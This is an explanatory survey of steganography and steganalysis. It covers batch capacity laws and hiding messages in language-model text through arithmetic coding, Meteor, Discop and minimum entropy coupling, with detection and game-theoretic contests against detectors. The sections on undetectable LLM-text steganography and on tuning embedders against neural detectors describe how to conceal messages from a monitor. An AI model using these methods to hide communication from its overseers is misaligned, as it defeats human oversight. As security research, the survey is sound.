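A sender with many photographs can divide the payload among them, which Ker calls batch steganography. The Warden can respond with pooled steganalysis, combining the evidence from all the photographs into one verdict on the sender. The same mathematics applies to a single large image, because one can treat its regions as a batch.

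Suppose a payload raises a detector's score for each image by a tenth of the score's standard deviation. For one image, P<sub>E</sub> is 48%. If the Warden averages the scores of 400 independent images, the average has a standard deviation a twentieth as large, so the same shift is two standard deviations and P<sub>E</sub> falls to 16%. With 1,600 images, the shift would be four standard deviations. If the shift is proportional to the payload, the sender must halve the payload in each image to bring it back to two, so four times as many images carry only twice the total payload.

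The proof for batches assumes that all images are equally suitable for hiding data and that the sender and the Warden both know the size of the batch. Real images differ in suitability, so the sender must decide how to divide the payload among them, and the Warden how to weight their detection scores. In 2010 Ker reported that only a few special cases of this contest had been solved and that nobody knew a good pooling strategy.

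### When sender and Warden use different detectors

A sender can use a detector to find the images that are safest to alter. *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) studies how the total payload grows with the size of the batch when the sender does this. The sender measures how far the detector's score for each image moves as the payload grows. A greedy sender fills the images whose scores move least and leaves the rest empty. A shift-limited sender gives each image enough payload to move its score by a fixed amount, and fills any image whose score never moves that far.

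The experiments used HILL on greyscale versions of 75,000 photographs from the second ALASKA contest. Sender and Warden each had one of four detectors: a rich-model classifier, SRNet, EfficientNet or Xu2, a third neural network. For batches of 16 to 4,096 images, Dworetzky and Fridrich found the payload that kept the Warden's P<sub>E</sub> at 20%, then fitted a curve proportional to n<sup>γ</sup>, where n is the number of images. These are the exponents γ for the shift-limited sender:

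| Warden's detector | Sender uses rich model | Sender uses SRNet | Sender uses EfficientNet | Sender uses Xu2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich model | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| SRNet | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| EfficientNet | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Xu2 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

When both sides use the same detector, the payload that can be hidden grows as the batch size raised to a power between 0.77 and 0.85, well above the 0.5 of a square root law. At 0.85, a batch of 4,096 images can carry about 111 times the payload of a batch of 16, compared with 16 times under a square root law. Fridrich's group found an exponent of about 0.85 in an earlier study of batches of up to 16,000 images.

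A high exponent doesn't necessarily mean a large payload. When both sides used the rich model, the payload grew more slowly than when both used SRNet, but it was about three times larger because the rich model is a weaker detector.

The greedy sender had a lower exponent whenever its detector differed from the Warden's, even when the sender's was better. Against a Warden with the rich model, the exponent was 0.72 if the sender also used the rich model, but between 0.67 and 0.70 if the sender used a neural network. When the sender used the rich model and the Warden used Xu2, the exponent was only 0.13, so 256 times as many images carried about twice the payload. Dworetzky and Fridrich conclude that a mismatch generally lowers both the exponent and the payload, whoever has the better detector. The shift-limited sender is a partial exception, because a few of its mismatched pairs had exponents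 equal to or slightly above the matched one.

The high exponents arise because some images barely respond to embedding. Suppose the share of images whose squared score shift is below x is proportional to x<sup>β</sup> when x is small. Among n images, the i-th smallest squared shift is then roughly proportional to (i/n)<sup>1/β</sup>. A greedy sender who fills k images gives the Warden total evidence of about

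$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\frac in\right)^{1/\beta}\approx\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}\,n\left(\frac kn\right)^{(1+\beta)/\beta}$$

This total stays constant only if k grows as n<sup>1/(1+β)</sup>. For Xu2, β is 0.326, so images with a thousandth of the squared shift are still about a tenth as common. The formula predicts an exponent of 0.75, and the greedy sender's measured exponent was 0.74.

If the sender's detector ranks images differently from the Warden's, some images that look safe to the sender move the Warden's score a lot. Dworetzky and Fridrich describe the mismatch by a number θ, which is zero for identical detectors, and derive

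$$\gamma=\frac{1-\theta}{1+\beta}$$

With SRNet's β of 0.386, a θ of 0.3 would be enough to reduce the exponent from 0.72 to about 0.5.

These results don't contradict the square root law, because images that barely respond are the free bits excluded from Ker's 2017 theorem. Suppose instead that a payload α<sub>i</sub> always moves image i's score by at least aα<sub>i</sub>, where a is the same positive number for every image. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, the Warden's evidence is at least a²∑α<sub>i</sub>². For a total payload P, this sum is smallest when the sender spreads P evenly, which gives a²P²/n. Keeping the evidence below a limit δ therefore requires

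$$P\le\frac{\sqrt{\delta n}}{a}$$

and the square root returns. Faster growth needs a steady supply of images with responses ever closer to zero.

These exponents also describe four particular detectors, whereas the law concerns the best possible one. An image that barely affects SRNet's score may still contain evidence for another detector, and the losses from mismatch suggest that many such images do. For some mismatched pairs, growth had begun to slow in the largest batches, so the fitted exponents may be too high for even larger batches. The experiments also used only one collection of photographs, and the scores came from a statistical model of each image's response, which saved computing time.

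Some of Dworetzky and Fridrich's assumptions favour the Warden, who knows the total payload size and how the sender divides it. Even so, a sender who can copy the Warden's detector gains a great deal. They advise the Warden to keep the detector secret and make it different from any the sender is likely to have.

### Claims that capacity is linear

Some theorists regard the square root law as a product of its assumptions. Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013), in *Reliable Deniable Communication*, point out that other models, including one by Wang and Moulin, allow the payload to grow in proportion to the data. They attribute the conflict to a disagreement about what kind of sender is realistic. Each result is correct for the sender it assumes. Wang and Moulin's sender knows the exact distribution of covers and can reproduce it, while Ker's sender cannot.

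Capacity can also be linear if the detector is fixed. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (Harmsen and Pearlman, 2008) defines capacity relative to a given detector, as the highest rate at which the sender can communicate reliably while the chance of being flagged goes to zero. In one example, the detector flags a binary string if more than half of its digits are 1. At least half of all strings pass, so a sender on a noiseless channel can assign a message to each of them and convey at least n − 1 bits in n digits without ever being flagged. The square root law still holds, because a Warden free to choose another test could compare the strings with real covers.

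Detection also depends on how well the Warden knows the covers. In the million-pixel example, counting ones works only because the Warden knows that p is exactly 0.5. If p could be anywhere between 0.499 and 0.501, the expected count would be uncertain by 1,000 in either direction, twice the 500 by which a payload of 2,000 shifts it. With 100 million pixels, the uncertainty would be 100,000, while a payload of 20,000 would shift the count by 5,000.

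Che and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a sender who hides a transmission in channel noise. The sender is either silent or transmitting, and the Warden receives a noisier signal than the receiver does. If everyone knows the exact noise levels, the sender and receiver need no shared key, but the hidden message can grow only with the square root of the number of transmitted digits. If the noise levels are fixed but everyone knows only the ranges they fall within, the message can grow in proportion to the number of digits.

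For example, suppose the Warden knows only that noise flips between 10% and 12% of the digits, with every value in that range equally likely. A sender who raises the share of flipped digits by 0.1 percentage points shifts the range by a twentieth of its width. Even after observing unlimited digits, a Warden who relies on that share would have a P<sub>E</sub> of 47.5%. This protection lasts only while the Warden cannot measure the noise when the sender is silent.

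Ker's *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (2010) takes up the same problem for hidden messages and reaches a different answer, a parallel to the square root law for a Warden with imperfect knowledge of covers. How fast capacity grows therefore depends on what each side knows:

| Sender's knowledge of covers | Warden's knowledge of covers | Growth of secure capacity |
|---|---|---|
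| Exact | Any | Linear |
| Imperfect | Exact | Square root, if there are no free bits |
| Imperfect | Imperfect | Square root in Ker's model, linear in that of Che and colleagues |

A sender never knows the statistics of photographs perfectly, and tests on real images fit square-root growth much better than linear growth. A sender who hides a message in text from a language model has an advantage, because the model gives the exact probability of every possible next word.

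## Hidden messages in text and their detection

Hiding a message in an existing text is much harder than hiding one in a photograph. A pixel can be made one level brighter without anybody noticing, but replacing a word usually changes the meaning, tone or grammar, and many words have no acceptable substitute. Ziegler, Deng and Rush (2019), in *Neural Linguistic Steganography*, give the capacity of one editing method as 2 bits per tweet. A photograph of 512 by 512 pixels holds about 26,000 bits at 0.1 bits per pixel.

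A sender can also hide bits in the formatting without changing the words, for example with extra spaces, invisible characters or identical-looking letters from another alphabet. But *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) points out that copying or converting a document can erase such marks, and that statistical tests on spacing and punctuation can detect them.

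### Swapping synonyms

Synonym substitution, an early method, hides a message by replacing words with synonyms. Sender and receiver might agree that "begin" stands for 0 and "commence" for 1, and the sender then uses whichever word matches the next bit of the message.

Suppose people write "begin" nine times as often as "commence", and a sender hides one bit in each choice between them. In 1,000 places where either word would fit, ordinary text has about 900 uses of "begin" and 100 of "commence". Encrypted bits are 0 and 1 equally often, so stego texts have about 500 of each word. LSB replacement leaves the same kind of trace in images when it evens out pairs of brightness levels. In text, a Warden with enough messages can find the trace by counting words. Some substitutes also fit badly in context, such as "commence" in a casual note about dinner.

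Designers responded by checking each substitute against phrases in large text collections and choosing codes that keep overall word frequencies unchanged. Newer methods remove a word and have BERT, a language model trained to fill gaps, suggest replacements. All of these methods can still hide data only in the few words that have good alternatives. Yan and colleagues also note that methods based on editing lack a proof of security.

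### Letting a language model write the text

A sender can also hide a message by generating a new text. A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Normally a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The sender can use encrypted message bits in place of the random draw, because they look random to anyone without the key. The receiver runs the same model on the text to get the same probabilities, then works out which bits led to each choice.

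Arithmetic coding, a technique borrowed from data compression, does this by giving each word a share of the interval from 0 to 1. Suppose the text so far is "We walked to the" and the model allows four words:

| Next word | Probability | Interval | Message bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| station | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 |
| park | 0.25 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 10 |
| shop | 0.125 | 0.75 to 0.875 | 110 |
| river | 0.125 | 0.875 to 1 | 111 |

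If the encrypted message is 10110, the sender reads it as the binary fraction 0.10110, or 0.6875. This lies in the interval assigned to "park", so the sender writes that word. Every fraction in that interval begins with 10 in binary, so the receiver recovers those two bits. The sender then stretches the interval to run from 0 to 1, which turns 0.6875 into 0.75, or 0.110 in binary. The digits 110 are the three remaining bits, and the sender uses them to choose the next word.

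Random bits begin with 0 half the time and with 10 a quarter of the time, so each word appears exactly as often as the model would normally choose it. The average payload is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.75 bits. This is the entropy of the choice, which is the most any method can hide without changing the probabilities.

A model's word probabilities are rarely exactly ½, ¼ or ⅛. If the model gives "tea" 0.4 and "coffee" 0.6, the interval for "coffee" runs from 0.4 to 1 and contains binary fractions beginning with either bit. Arithmetic coding carries the narrowed interval forward until later words determine the bit, so it wastes almost no capacity in a long text. But any message of finite length has a probability of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and the model's probabilities for whole texts almost never match these exactly, so a slight distortion remains.

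Ziegler and colleagues tested the method by having GPT-2, a language model from 2019, continue news articles. With the model's probabilities unaltered, the divergence from ordinary GPT-2 output was about 4 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. The match with the model was closest at about 4 hidden bits per word, but human readers accepted the sentences as readily as real ones only at about 1 bit per word, after the researchers had made GPT-2 favour its most likely words. *Near-imperceptible Neural Linguistic Steganography via Self-Adjusting Arithmetic Coding* (Shen, Ji and Han, 2020) refined the method, and 51% of the resulting texts fooled human readers.

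### Matching the model exactly

Several methods try to remove the remaining distortion. Rejection sampling, which Hopper and colleagues proved secure in 2002, works with text as it does with photographs. The sender has the model write drafts until the shared secret function turns one into the right bit. Ding, Chen and colleagues point out in *Discop* that this function must give 0 and 1 equally often. If it assigned 0 to "coffee" and 1 to "tea", each word would appear half of the time instead of 60% and 40%. The sender therefore needs passages long enough to have many possible versions.

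*Meteor*, by Kaptchuk, Jois and colleagues, describes a method designed for realistic sources such as text, which encodes each word separately. It chooses a word as arithmetic coding does, but sends only the leading bits that all fractions in the word's interval share. "Tea" conveys a 0, while "coffee" conveys nothing and the sender must try the same bits again. Reusing them unchanged would make the next word depend on this one in an unnatural way, so Meteor encrypts them afresh at each step. The choice between tea and coffee conveys 0.4 bits on average, although its entropy is 0.97 bits.

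Researchers disagree about how secure Meteor is. *Shifting-Merging* (2025) calls it perfectly secure, while Yan and colleagues say that its security is computational and that it does not preserve the distribution exactly. Ding and colleagues add that the published code discards unlikely tokens and rounds the other probabilities, which would distort the output regardless of the theoretical guarantee.

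Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, characterise all methods that match the model exactly. A coupling is a table of joint probabilities with fixed row and column totals. Here is one for a single encrypted bit and the choice of drink:

| | Tea | Coffee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Bit 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
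| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

To send a 0, the sender writes "tea" four times out of five and "coffee" otherwise. To send a 1, the sender always writes "coffee". The column totals ensure that each word appears with the probability the model assigns it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues prove that a method is perfectly secure if and only if it follows such a table.

Many tables have the same totals. If every entry were simply the product of its row and column totals, the word would reveal nothing about the bit. The information that a stego text S carries about the encrypted message X is

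$$I(X;S)=H(X)+H(S)-H(X,S)$$

where H is entropy. The totals fix H(X) and H(S), so the best table is the one with the lowest joint entropy H(X,S), the minimum entropy coupling. The table above is the best for one bit and conveys 0.61 bits. "Tea" proves that the bit was 0, while "coffee" makes 1 the likelier value, with probability 5/6. The receiver keeps updating these probabilities with each new word until almost no doubt is left.

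Longer blocks of message bits waste less capacity, but finding the exact minimum is computationally intractable in general. Fast approximations come within one bit of it, a gap that *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) counts as a continuing loss of capacity. In tests by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 10-bit blocks took about a tenth as long as running GPT-2, and 20-bit blocks took about ten times as long as running it. With the larger blocks, their method hid more per token than arithmetic coding or Meteor in text, speech and images. Fewer than one bit in a million was received incorrectly.

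Discop, from 2023, uses random numbers that sender and receiver both generate from the key. If the shared number is 0.2, it falls in the interval for "tea", and shifting it by 0.5, half the range from 0 to 1, gives 0.7, which falls in the interval for "coffee". The sender writes "tea" for a 0 and "coffee" for a 1, and the receiver can tell which bit was sent. If the shared number is 0.45, both 0.45 and 0.95 fall in the interval for "coffee", so the receiver knows that the word carries no bit. This happens a fifth of the time, so each word carries 0.8 bits on average. A random number shifted by 0.5 is still random, so the word frequencies don't change.

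When there are more than two candidate words, the probability of the most likely word limits how much the basic version of Discop can carry, to little more than 1 bit in the "station" example. The full version arranges the words in a tree and makes a series of two-way choices, such as first between "station" and the other three words, then between "park" and the remaining two. This raises the average to the full 1.75 bits.

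| Method | Match with the model | Average bits from the tea-or-coffee choice | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | Secure against realistic computing power | Needs longer passages | Drafts double with each extra bit per passage |
| Arithmetic coding | Very close | Almost 0.97 in a long text | Slight distortion |
| Meteor | Secure against realistic computing power | 0.40 | Unused entropy |
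| Minimum entropy coupling | Exact | 0.61 for one-bit blocks, more for longer ones | Computing time and rare errors |
| Discop | Exact if the shared numbers are truly random | 0.80 | Some unused entropy |

The remaining trade-off between exactness and capacity has nearly disappeared. In *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026), Yan and colleagues criticise the coupling method as too slow for a full vocabulary. They report that their own method keeps the distribution unchanged and uses close to 100% of the entropy in experiments.

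### When the receiver reads different tokens

All of these methods except rejection sampling assume that the receiver sees the same tokens the sender chose, but the receiver gets only the text. A model might produce "any" followed by "one", while the receiver's software treats "anyone" as a single token. The receiver then computes the wrong probabilities and may lose the rest of the message.

A simple remedy is to remove any candidate token that could cause confusion, but then the output no longer exactly matches the model's probabilities. SyncPool, a method from 2025, groups tokens when one of them begins with another. Message bits determine the group, and shared random numbers determine the token within it. This preserves the probabilities and removes this source of error, but the capacity falls to zero if the model may use its whole vocabulary. Presumably this is because single letters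 are themselves tokens, and so many other tokens begin with them that the groups merge. ReTokSync, from 2026, intervenes only when an ambiguity occurs. It is fast and preserves the probabilities, but cannot rule out every error. According to Yan and colleagues, no method yet combines an exact match, error-free reading and little computation.

The two computers must also agree on the probabilities. Hosted models can return different probabilities for the same prompt on different occasions, which is enough to break the decoding. An active Warden can disrupt it further by rewording every message, without needing to detect which ones hide something. Researchers have responded with error-correcting codes and schemes that tolerate some changed words, but these lengthen the text or reduce how much it can hide.

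### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee for an exact method is narrow: its stego texts have the same distribution as texts that the same model would produce without a message, given the same prompt and settings. It does not promise that they resemble human writing. If P<sub>H</sub> is the distribution of human text, P<sub>M</sub> that of the model's output and P<sub>S</sub> that of the stego texts, then P<sub>S</sub> = P<sub>M</sub> implies

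$$D(P_H\,\|\,P_S)=D(P_H\,\|\,P_M)$$

A Warden who expects human writing can therefore detect the stego texts exactly as well as the model's ordinary output.

Careless use can break even this guarantee. Yan and colleagues observe that in most experiments the text stops abruptly when the message runs out, unlike ordinary output. The sender could avoid this by continuing with random bits until the model ends the text.

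### Text steganalysers

Yan and colleagues review 60 neural detectors of hidden messages in text, published since 2019. Early ones used recurrent networks, which process words in order, or convolutional networks, which detect odd short phrases. Detectors built on BERT later became the most common. Only five use large language models. One of these studies fine-tuned open models to label texts, and another prompted ChatGPT with up to 32 labelled examples and a new sentence to classify.

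The usual test uses human-written sentences from film reviews, Twitter or news articles as covers. A model produces the stego texts by continuing the opening words of those sentences. A detector can therefore score well by recognising machine writing, without finding any trace of the message.

Pang (2024), in *FreStega*, included the comparison needed to separate the two. Pang trained three detectors, all using BERT, to distinguish human texts from the output of several language models, with and without a hidden message. These are the average F1 scores for Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters:

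| Llama 2 output | Film reviews: bits per token | Film reviews: F1 | Shakespearean style: bits per token | Shakespearean style: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 0 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Arithmetic coding | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Meteor | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Discop | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.96 |

The detectors did about equally well whether or not the reviews contained a hidden message. The small differences mean little, because scores varied by several percentage points between runs. The detectors had learned to recognise Llama 2's writing. Pang's set-up made that fairly easy, because the model wrote every review in response to the same prompt and its reviews repeated the same three-word sequences far more than human ones did.

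The payloads are also much smaller than with GPT-2, which Pang attributes to the training that makes chat models' answers more predictable. At 0.25 bits per token, a 128-bit message needs about 512 tokens, or twelve of these one-sentence reviews. Pang's description of Discop matches its basic version, so the full version might need fewer tokens.

These results also change what it means for a detector to transfer to an unseen embedder. Two exact methods that use the same model and prompt produce identically distributed text, so a detector trained on one must work equally well on the other and flag ordinary output from that model at the same rate. A change in the model's distribution, however, can defeat the detector.

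Pang's FreStega makes such a change by raising the probability of words common in the kind of text the sender wants to imitate and making the model's choices slightly less predictable. About 100 sample texts were enough to guide it. With FreStega, the average scores for Llama 2 fell to between 0.68 and 0.71 in both styles, even though Pang retrained the detectors each time. If half of the test texts were written by humans, flagging everything would score 0.67. A detector built on a newer language model might do better.

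Recognising machine writing is less useful for finding hidden messages when many innocent people post it. Suppose a platform carries a million posts, of which 100 are machine-written and contain hidden messages, and another 100,000 are ordinary model output. A perfect detector of machine writing would flag all 100,100, and about one in a thousand of those would contain a message. If there were only 100 innocent machine-written posts, half of the flagged posts would contain one. Ding and colleagues argue that generated text is now common enough to pass without suspicion. Pang replies that people still write most posts on the main social networks, and that many of these networks look for bots.

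Senders who hide messages in photographs imitate innocent photographs imperfectly, so a better detector could always be found. A sender who uses text can choose a setting where the innocent messages are themselves written by a known model. If the sender uses the same model, prompts and settings, and a hiding method that exactly preserves the model's output distribution, no detector can do better than guessing, however many examples the Warden collects.

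## What a side loses by fixing its method first

A sender who matches the distribution of innocent messages exactly can ignore the Warden's choice of detector. Every other sender leaves some trace, and the Warden's chance of finding it depends partly on who has to choose a method first. HUGO's designers had to choose first in the BOSS contest, and a Warden who installs a detector and leaves it unchanged also chooses first. Game theory can quantify the disadvantage of choosing first.

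### A game with two areas

Suppose a sender can hide a payload in either the textured or the smooth areas of a photograph, and the Warden's detector can watch only one of the two. The table gives the probability of detection:

| | Detector watches textured areas | Detector watches smooth areas |
|---|---|---|
| Payload in textured areas | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Payload in smooth areas | 0.05 | 0.80 |

Suppose also that the detector flags 5% of innocent photographs whichever area it checks, so a detection rate of 0.05 is no better than chance. The restriction to one area stands for a limited tolerance for false alarms, since a Warden who ran both tests and acted on either would raise almost twice as many.

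A sender who knows that the Warden watches textured areas hides the payload in smooth ones, and detection is 0.05. The Warden does no better if the sender knows it watches smooth areas, because the sender then uses textured ones. The sender also loses by being predictable, though not as much. If the Warden knows that the payload is always in textured areas, detection is 0.40.

Now let the Warden draw at random for each photograph, watching textured areas with probability q. Detection is then

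$$0.40q+0.05(1-q)=0.05+0.35q$$

for a payload in textured areas and

$$0.05q+0.80(1-q)=0.80-0.75q$$

for a payload in smooth ones. The two are equal when q = 0.75/1.10, or about 0.68, and both are then about 0.29. The Warden spends most of the effort on textured areas, where the detector is weaker, because the sender has more reason to hide there.

The Warden can announce the 0.68 without losing anything, because a sender who knows it faces the same risk in both areas and gains nothing by preferring one. The sender can also announce its strategy safely, since hiding in textured areas 68% of the time keeps detection at 0.29 whichever area the Warden watches.

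| What the opponent knows | Detection |
|---|---|
| The area the Warden watches | 0.05 |
| The Warden's odds, but not the draw | 0.29 |
| The sender's odds, but not the draw | 0.29 |
| That the sender always uses textured areas | 0.40 |

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two middle rows always agree in games of this kind. His minimax theorem covers any game between two sides with exactly opposed interests and a finite number of options. If p is the sender's probability of using textured areas and D(p, q) the resulting detection rate, then

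$$\max_q\min_p D(p,q)=\min_p\max_q D(p,q)$$

On the left side of the equation, the Warden announces its odds and the sender replies, while on the right the sender announces its odds and the Warden replies. The two sides are equal, so the order of moves does not matter as long as both players can randomise and keep the result secret.

### How the protection fails

The Warden has to draw a detector afresh for every photograph, so that a sender learns nothing from one verdict about which detector will check the next. Suppose the Warden instead draws once and keeps the same detector for a year. A sender who hides a payload in textured areas and learns that it was flagged can conclude, with 94% confidence, that the detector watches textured areas. Hiding in smooth areas from then on lowers the probability of detection from 0.29 to about 0.09, allowing for the 6% chance that this conclusion is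 wrong.

A fresh draw also has a weakness if the sender can submit the same photograph repeatedly without penalty. Each attempt gets through with probability 0.71, so at least one of three gets through 98% of the time. A Warden could prevent this by deriving the draw from the photograph and a secret key, so that the same photograph always gets the same test. The sender could still get another draw by changing the photograph slightly.

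A more serious problem is that the table may be incomplete. If the sender can also hide data in the file's metadata, which neither test examines, the chance of detection is 0.05 whatever odds the Warden chooses. Randomising among detectors protects only against methods that at least one of them can catch.

### Games of adaptive embedding

Early adaptive embedders put all their changes in the least predictable parts of an image, so an informed Warden knew exactly where to look. Johnson, Schöttle and colleagues recount in *Adaptive Steganography and Steganalysis with Fixed-Size Embedding* that one such embedder turned out to be easier to detect than random placement, once the detector took account of how the embedder chose positions. They analyse the problem as a game.

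In this model, a cover is a string of N independent bits. Bit i is 1 with probability f<sub>i</sub>, which is always above one half, so a higher f<sub>i</sub> makes the bit more predictable. The sender flips exactly k bits and may choose them at random. The Warden sees the whole string, knows all the probabilities and the sender's odds, and has unlimited computing power. In earlier versions of the game, the Warden could look at only one position. The Warden gains a point for each correct verdict and loses a point for each wrong one, and the sender's score is the negative of the Warden's.

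The Warden's best reply is to compare how likely the string is as a stego object and as a cover. If the sender flips one bit, choosing bit i with probability a<sub>i</sub>, the ratio is

$$\frac{P_S(x)}{P_C(x)}=\sum_i a_i\,r_i,\qquad r_i=\begin{cases}(1-f_i)/f_i & \text{if } x_i=1\\ f_i/(1-f_i) & \text{if } x_i=0\end{cases}$$

When covers and stego objects are equally common, the Warden flags every string with a ratio above 1. This test takes a weighted sum of the evidence from all positions, much like the linear classifiers steganalysts use in practice.

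Johnson and colleagues solve the game completely for strings of two bits with one flip. Take f<sub>1</sub> = 0.7 and f<sub>2</sub> = 0.8, so the first bit is the less predictable one. Their formulas give these results against the best detector:

| How often the sender flips the first bit | P<sub>E</sub> |
|---|---|
| Always | 30.0% |
| 84% of the time | 33.2% |
| Half of the time | 31.5% |
| Never | 20.0% |

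The best choice is 84%. Always using the less predictable bit is worse than tossing a coin to choose between the two, even though the more predictable bit is a worse hiding place on its own.

Fixing a detector first hurts the Warden mainly when the detector has a blind spot. Against a sender who always flips the first bit, the best detector flags a string whenever that bit is 0. If the Warden fixes this rule in advance, the sender flips the second bit instead and the error rises to 50%. If the Warden instead fixes a rule that flags everything except two 1s, the sender's best reply gives an error of 34.0%, barely worse than the 33.2% of the best randomised detector. This rule uses both bits, so the sender can't escape it by switching from one to the other.

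The Warden has to randomise to get from 34.0% to 33.2%. When the sender uses the best odds, the string 1, 0 is equally likely to be a stego object or a cover, and the Warden must flag it 80% of the time. Flagging it always or never would give the sender a reason to change those odds. Johnson and colleagues show that, for two bits, the Warden must randomise whenever one bit is more predictable than the other, but they add that every practical detector is deterministic.

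For longer strings, Johnson and colleagues prove the weaker result that flipping only the k least predictable bits is never an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. If the sender used only those k bits, the best detector would ignore the others, and the sender could lower the risk by moving one flip to an ignored bit. The proof requires that stego objects be neither too rare nor too common and that the detector never face an exact tie. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the sender must use every position at least occasionally.

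These results show the general form of a good strategy but don't produce one for real images, because neighbouring pixels are not independent and the number of possible detectors grows very quickly with the number of bits. With N bits there are 2<sup>N</sup> strings, so there are 2<sup>2<sup>N</sup></sup> ways to choose which strings to flag. For five bits, that is already more than four billion.

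The two sides' interests may also not be exactly opposed, since a sender gains nothing when the Warden flags someone else's innocent image. In *CNN-based Steganalysis and Parametric Adversarial Embedding*, Shi, Tondi and colleagues (2019) prove that maximising missed detections and maximising the average error lead to the same equilibria in their game, because the sender's choices can't affect the false-alarm rate. Giboulot, Pevný and Ker (2023), in *The Non-Zero-Sum Game of Steganography in Heterogeneous Environments*, drop the assumption that the two sides' interests are exactly opposed.

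### Tuning an embedder to one detector

A sender who knows the detector can use its score as the measure of distortion and choose changes that lower it. Pevný and Ker (2018) tried this in *Exploring non-additive distortion in steganography*. Syndrome-trellis codes normally need a separate distortion value for changing each pixel, but a detector's score depends on how the changes combine. Pevný and Ker modified the codes to handle such measures, although the result isn't always the best possible.

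The stego objects were highly detectable unless the Warden had to fix the detector first. A Warden who commits to a detector is vulnerable to an embedder built around it, but that embedder is a poor choice against a Warden who can still respond. In a separate test, Pevný and Ker used their codes to minimise S-UNIWARD's distortion more faithfully by accounting for interactions between embedding changes. This reduced the distortion but made the payload easier to detect.

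Kodovský, Fridrich and Holub had described the underlying danger in 2011, when they found the trace left by the cut-off in HUGO's model. An embedder tuned to an incomplete model of covers will badly disturb a statistic outside the model if that slightly reduces the disturbance to one inside it. The better the optimisation, the more consistently this happens. A detector is also an incomplete model of covers, because it measures only what helped it in training.

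### Embedding against a neural network

Neural detectors make this kind of tuning easier, because anyone who has the network can compute how a small change to any part of the image would affect the detector's score. *CNN Based Adversarial Embedding with Minimum Alteration for Image Steganography* (2018), by Tang, Li, Tan, Barni and Huang, uses this information to adjust the penalties that an ordinary embedder assigns to possible changes. It lowers the penalty for a change that would reduce the detector's score and raises the penalty for the opposite change. The receiver can still extract the whole message in the usual way.

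The method adjusts as few embedding costs as it can, stopping once the detector classifies the image as clean. A coefficient carries the most information when it is equally likely to go up or down, so making the costs of the two changes unequal means the sender must make more changes for the same payload. Adjusting too many costs could also leave new traces for other detectors to find.

Tang and co-workers tested the method on 256 by 256 pixel JPEG images with J-UNIWARD as the ordinary embedder. The target was a 20-layer network for JPEG images that Xu published in 2017, a successor to XuNet that often goes by the same name. They then retrained it on the adversarial images. These are its average errors:

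| Bits per non-zero coefficient | Ordinary embedding | Adversarial embedding, before retraining | Adversarial embedding, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43.2% | 68.3% | 47.5% |
| 0.2 | 33.6% | 65.6% | 40.4% |
| 0.4 | 18.1% | 58.5% | 25.8% |
| 0.5 | 13.2% | 56.2% | 19.2% |

An error above 50% is possible because the detector's threshold stays fixed. At 0.4 bits, the network missed 99.6% of adversarial images while still flagging 17.5% of covers, so it flagged stego images far less often than real covers. A Warden who received 100 pictures from one sender and saw no flags would have grounds for suspicion, since about 17 of 100 innocent pictures should set off false alarms.

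Retraining removed most of the sender's advantage. At 0.4 bits, a network trained on the same covers with ordinary stego objects had an error of 18.7%. Adversarial embedding still raised the error about 7 percentage points above that, even against a Warden who knew about it and had examples.

The original method also helps the Warden because anyone can repeat its search for the smallest number of adjusted costs and generate matching training images. Shi and colleagues therefore let the sender choose what share of the costs to adjust, which the Warden has to guess when retraining. Adjusting a smaller share hides the adjustment better but pushes the detector less towards the wrong answer. Shi and colleagues compute the equilibrium of this game and show that the Warden improves detection by training on the sender's equilibrium mixture of shares. *Deep Learning for Steganalysis of Diverse Data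 Types* (2023), a survey, describes a second version of the game in which the Warden minimises missed detections at a fixed false-alarm rate.

### Playing the rounds in advance

The sender doesn't have to wait for the Warden to retrain. *Explicit Optimization of min max Steganographic Game*, by Bernard, Bas, Klein and Pevný, presents a procedure for simulating both sides on the sender's own computer. In each round, the sender makes stego objects that are as hard as possible for the most successful detector trained so far to detect, then trains a new detector on those objects and adds it to the collection.

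With adversarial embedding of the kind Tang and co-workers devised, a retrained XuNet's error rose from 7.1% to 20.7% after eight rounds on JPEG images at quality 75 and a payload of 0.4 bits per non-zero coefficient. At quality 95, it rose from 23.4% to 49.2% by the third round.

This form of adversarial embedding attacks one detector at a time, so images that got past the latest detector were often still easy for older ones to detect. *Backpack* (Bernard, Bas and colleagues, 2022) instead adjusts the costs gradually and checks the whole collection of detectors at each step. Embedding changes are whole numbers, so a tiny adjustment to a cost usually has no effect on the image. Backpack therefore temporarily treats the changes as fractions, works out which way to move the costs, and brings the fractions closer to whole numbers as it proceeds. It keeps the message length constant throughout.

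The table shows errors at quality 75 and 0.4 bits per non-zero coefficient. The sender practised only against XuNet. The Warden trained each detector on images from the embedder it was tested against, so these figures already include retraining. GFR and DCTR are older detectors that use thousands of hand-designed statistics.

| Embedder | XuNet | SRNet | DCTR | GFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-UNIWARD | 7.5% | 6.0% | 16.2% | 10.0% |
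| Earlier adversarial method, seven rounds | 22.0% | 10.7% | 26.7% | 25.8% |
| Backpack, seven rounds | 47.6% | 15.6% | 32.9% | 31.5% |

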